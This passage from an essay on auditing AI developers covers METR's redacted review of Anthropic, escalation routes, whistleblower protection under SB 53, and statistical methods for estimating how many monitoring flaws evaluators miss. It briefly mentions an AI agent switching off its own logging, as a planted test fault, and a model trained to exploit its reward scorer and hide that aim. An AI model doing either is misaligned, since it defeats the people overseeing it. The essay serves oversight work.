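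This reason is plausible, but it applies most strongly to the evidence readers most need, because the details that best explain why Anthropic is speeding up are also the ones its competitors would most like to know. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, so it had a financial reason for secrecy as well as a safety reason. Either motive could have produced the same redactions, and an outsider cannot tell how much each contributed.

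| METR's conclusion | What readers can examine | What they must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast | The growth in benchmark scores and the range of estimates | Other evidence that METR used, and the accuracy of Anthropic's scores for unreleased models |
| AI causes most of the acceleration | METR's account of interviews and staff polls | Some of the evidence METR used to weigh AI against other causes |
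| No significant bottleneck is visible for the next 12 months | METR's warning that it changed its view of bottlenecks several times | The analysis of each bottleneck |

Public data provide only a limited check. thezvi points out that someone who looks only at released models can argue that progress jumped once and otherwise continued at its old pace. The scores of unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend, but those scores come from Anthropic.

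McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He and METR both relied on the company's data, so his agreement is not a second confirmation. It is more reassuring that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, since this makes it less likely they found one because they were looking for it.

METR's report includes a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the withheld items include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Such a table lets readers place less confidence in conclusions that depend heavily on withheld evidence. It also shows legislators and regulators what to ask for, and if Anthropic later publishes some of the material, anyone can compare it with METR's description.

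But the table cannot show how strong the hidden evidence is, or whether another analyst would interpret it the same way. METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid. METR concluded that the public has to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

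A list of redactions also cannot cover work that was never done. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between improving capabilities and safety. METR had not reached a conclusion on this, so it had no finding for Anthropic to redact. METR disclosed the change, so readers at least know that the check was dropped.

METR also disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work.

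A developer can also leave evidence out of its report without marking a redaction. In 2025 METR found that Anthropic's redactions to its sabotage report were accurately marked and, on balance, justified. The February 2026 report on automated research contained no specific redactions for METR to judge, but it relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that Anthropic had only summarised. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out. Evaluators should therefore list missing evidence as well as redactions.

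### Where an ignored finding can go

Charnock and colleagues describe four arrangements for escalating an unresolved finding to a higher authority. An evaluator may have no formal route, or may be able to take the finding to a senior employee responsible for safety, to the board or another oversight body, or to the government.

A senior employee can understand a technical finding and act on it within days, but may have approved the decision that the finding criticises. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that McCandlish is now the Responsible Scaling Officer. If METR contested a redaction with him, it would be appealing to someone who has already defended the redactions in public.

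A board can overrule that person, but it meets less often and may need help with the technical details. Charnock and colleagues suggest using OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. It would help if the contract sent a serious finding to one of these bodies automatically when nobody has resolved it within, say, 14 days. Otherwise an evaluator has to decide each time whether to go over its host's head. METR acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

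Governments have powers that boards lack, such as compelling a company to produce documents. thezvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could give lawmakers the full version of METR's report. Evaluators can also inform lawmakers directly. METR's *Updates* records that its president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony in September 2026 about the attack on Hugging Face. But testimony does not oblige a developer to fix anything, and an evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement may have to leave out the most useful details.

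California's SB 53 provides a narrower route, through which the state's Office of Emergency Services accepts reports of critical safety incidents from developers and members of the public. Developers must report an incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such incidents include a loss of control over a model that results in injury. A flaw in a monitoring system would usually not qualify if no model had exploited it, even though fixing the flaw before then would do the most good.

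### Protection for staff who report concerns

SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 itself. They may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a colleague in one of these roles who can investigate or correct the problem.

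Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. Anyone who uses it receives monthly updates on the investigation, and the company's officers and directors are briefed on the reports at least every three months. The company must exclude any officer or director accused of wrongdoing in a report from the briefings on it. In court, an employee must first show that the report contributed to a punishment. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons without the report.

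The permitted recipients do not include outside evaluators, so an OpenAI employee who told METR about a fault could not rely on this part of the law alone, though other laws might help. This matters to anyone in a similar position to the three safety employees OpenAI dismissed in October, because their dispute is partly about what staff may tell outsiders. The protection also does not appear to cover METR's own staff, because they do not work for the developer.

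An engineer who doesn't work on safety may not count as a covered employee either. California's general whistleblower law protects people who report suspected breaches of the law, but a dangerous practice may be legal. A promise not to discipline anyone for answering an embedded evaluator honestly would help with both gaps.

### Testing the evaluators

A board that receives only three findings cannot tell whether the company has few faults or the evaluators missed most of them. To find out, the company can plant some faults and count how many the evaluators notice. For example, a developer could add to its records an invented transcript in which an AI agent switches off its own logging. One trusted person keeps a sealed list of the planted faults, so the company can remove them afterwards and nobody mistakes them for real ones.

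Suppose the company plants ten faults, and the evaluators find eight of them along with 24 real ones. If planted and real faults are equally hard to find, the evaluators found about 80% of the real ones, which suggests there are about 24/0.8 = 30 real faults in total. But ten is a small sample, and a 95% confidence interval for the evaluators' success rate runs from about 44% to 97%. The test also measures only how well they find the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant.

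*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this kind on a whole model. The researchers trained a language model to exploit errors in the automated system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to investigate it without telling them about this aim. Three teams discovered it. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts and had no access to its training data or inner workings, did not. One hidden aim and four teams are too few to estimate a success rate, but the result supports giving evaluators more than the ability to send prompts.

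A second team can also repeat a random sample of the first team's work, as the colleges in Gujarat did with their back-checks. It should start from the raw records without seeing the first team's answers. In the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, people could have repeated a random sample of the analysis that the investigators gave to AI agents. At Anthropic, a second organisation with permission to see the redacted data could make its own estimate of the acceleration. This would test METR's interpretation but not the accuracy of the data, which would still come from Anthropic.

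The company can learn whether findings matter by keeping a log of each finding, the reply, any change to a decision and the result of a later check. Managers should write down what they intend to decide before they read the evaluators' report. Otherwise, they can easily believe afterwards that they would have made the change anyway. The number of accepted findings is a poor target, because evaluators could raise it by reporting trivial faults that are easy to fix.

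Publishing recommendations together with the reply lets outsiders do some of this tracking. In October 2025 METR published its recommendations on OpenAI's safety experiments for gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download, along with an account of how OpenAI had followed up on them.

An organisation can also test evaluators by scoring their forecasts. One common measure, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. An evaluator who gives a repair an 80% chance of holding scores 0.04 if it holds and 0.64 if it fails. An evaluator whose average over many forecasts is above 0.25 has done worse than someone who always answers 50%, since that person scores 0.25 every time.

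A judgment that the risk of catastrophe is low is almost impossible to score in this way, because a year without a catastrophe is likely even if the risk is unacceptably high. Evaluators should therefore also forecast events that will soon have a clear outcome. METR saw no significant bottleneck for the next 12 months, so it could estimate the probability that Anthropic's index will keep rising at least 1.5 times as fast as before, and check the result in November 2027.

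### Estimating how many flaws two teams missed

Planting faults takes effort and is limited by what the planter can imagine. Capture–recapture instead estimates the number of missed flaws from the real flaws that two teams find separately. Biologists use the same method to estimate fish populations, by marking and releasing one catch and then checking what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose team A finds 20 flaws and team B finds 15, of which 10 are on both lists. A found 10 of B's 15 flaws, or two-thirds. If B's flaws are typical, A also found two-thirds of all the flaws, so its 20 flaws imply a total of 30:

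estimated total = (A's flaws × B's flaws) / flaws in common = (20 × 15) / 10 = 30

Together the teams found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different flaws, so about five remain unfound. This estimate is very uncertain because the numbers are small. A standard approximation puts the upper end of a 95% confidence interval at about 36 flaws in total, so anywhere from none to about 11 could remain.

The method assumes that a flaw which one team finds is no more likely than any other to be found by the other team. Teams with the same training and tools usually break this assumption, because the same flaws are easy for both. They then overlap more than independent teams would, and since the overlap is the bottom of the fraction, the estimate comes out too low. Let *a* and *b* be the average chances that each team finds a flaw, and let *c* be the covariance between the two teams' chances, which is positive when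 both find the same flaws easy. With *N* flaws in all, the estimate will be roughly:

*N* × *ab* / (*ab* + *c*)

Suppose two teams examine a system with 100 flaws, and each team has an 80% chance of finding each of the 50 easy ones and a 20% chance of finding each of the 50 hard ones. On average, each team finds 50 flaws, 34 of which the other team also finds, so together they find 66. The formula gives a total of about 74, which would leave about eight flaws to find, but 34 actually remain.

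A flaw that neither team's method can detect has no effect on the estimate. If both teams test the home battery with sensors on the casing, neither will list a hot cell deep inside, however closely their lists agree.

Teams chosen for different specialities can cause the opposite error. If one looks mainly for security holes and the other for deception, they may have few findings in common even if each has found nearly everything in its own field, and the estimate will be too high. Careless record-keeping can also inflate the estimate if two teams describe the same flaw so differently that nobody matches the descriptions. The teams should hand in their lists before they talk to each other, and someone from neither team should do the matching.

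Software engineers have tested the method on inspections, in which several people look for defects in a design or program. *Estimating Software Fault Content Before Coding* (Eick, Loader and colleagues, 1992) introduced it to this field. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 2000) compared estimates from several versions of the method with the known number of defects in real inspections. With too few inspectors, no version was accurate enough, and the estimates could be much too low.

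They recommended a version called the jackknife, which allows for some defects being harder to find than others. In its simplest form, with *k* inspectors, it is:

estimated total = defects found + ((*k* − 1)/*k*) × defects that only one inspector found

If four inspectors find 25 defects, and eight of them were each noticed by only one inspector, the jackknife estimate of the total is 25 + ¾ × 8 = 31. *Capture–recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Petersson, Thelin and colleagues, 2004) reviewed the first decade of research and found that most evaluations favoured the jackknife, but that the field needed more experience of using the method in practice.

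The next time an AI developer invites several evaluators to attack its monitoring system, it could compare the flaws they find. If evaluators with similar methods find mostly different flaws, many more probably remain, and the developer should keep looking. If they find mostly the same ones, the developer should bring in someone with a different method before concluding that few are left.
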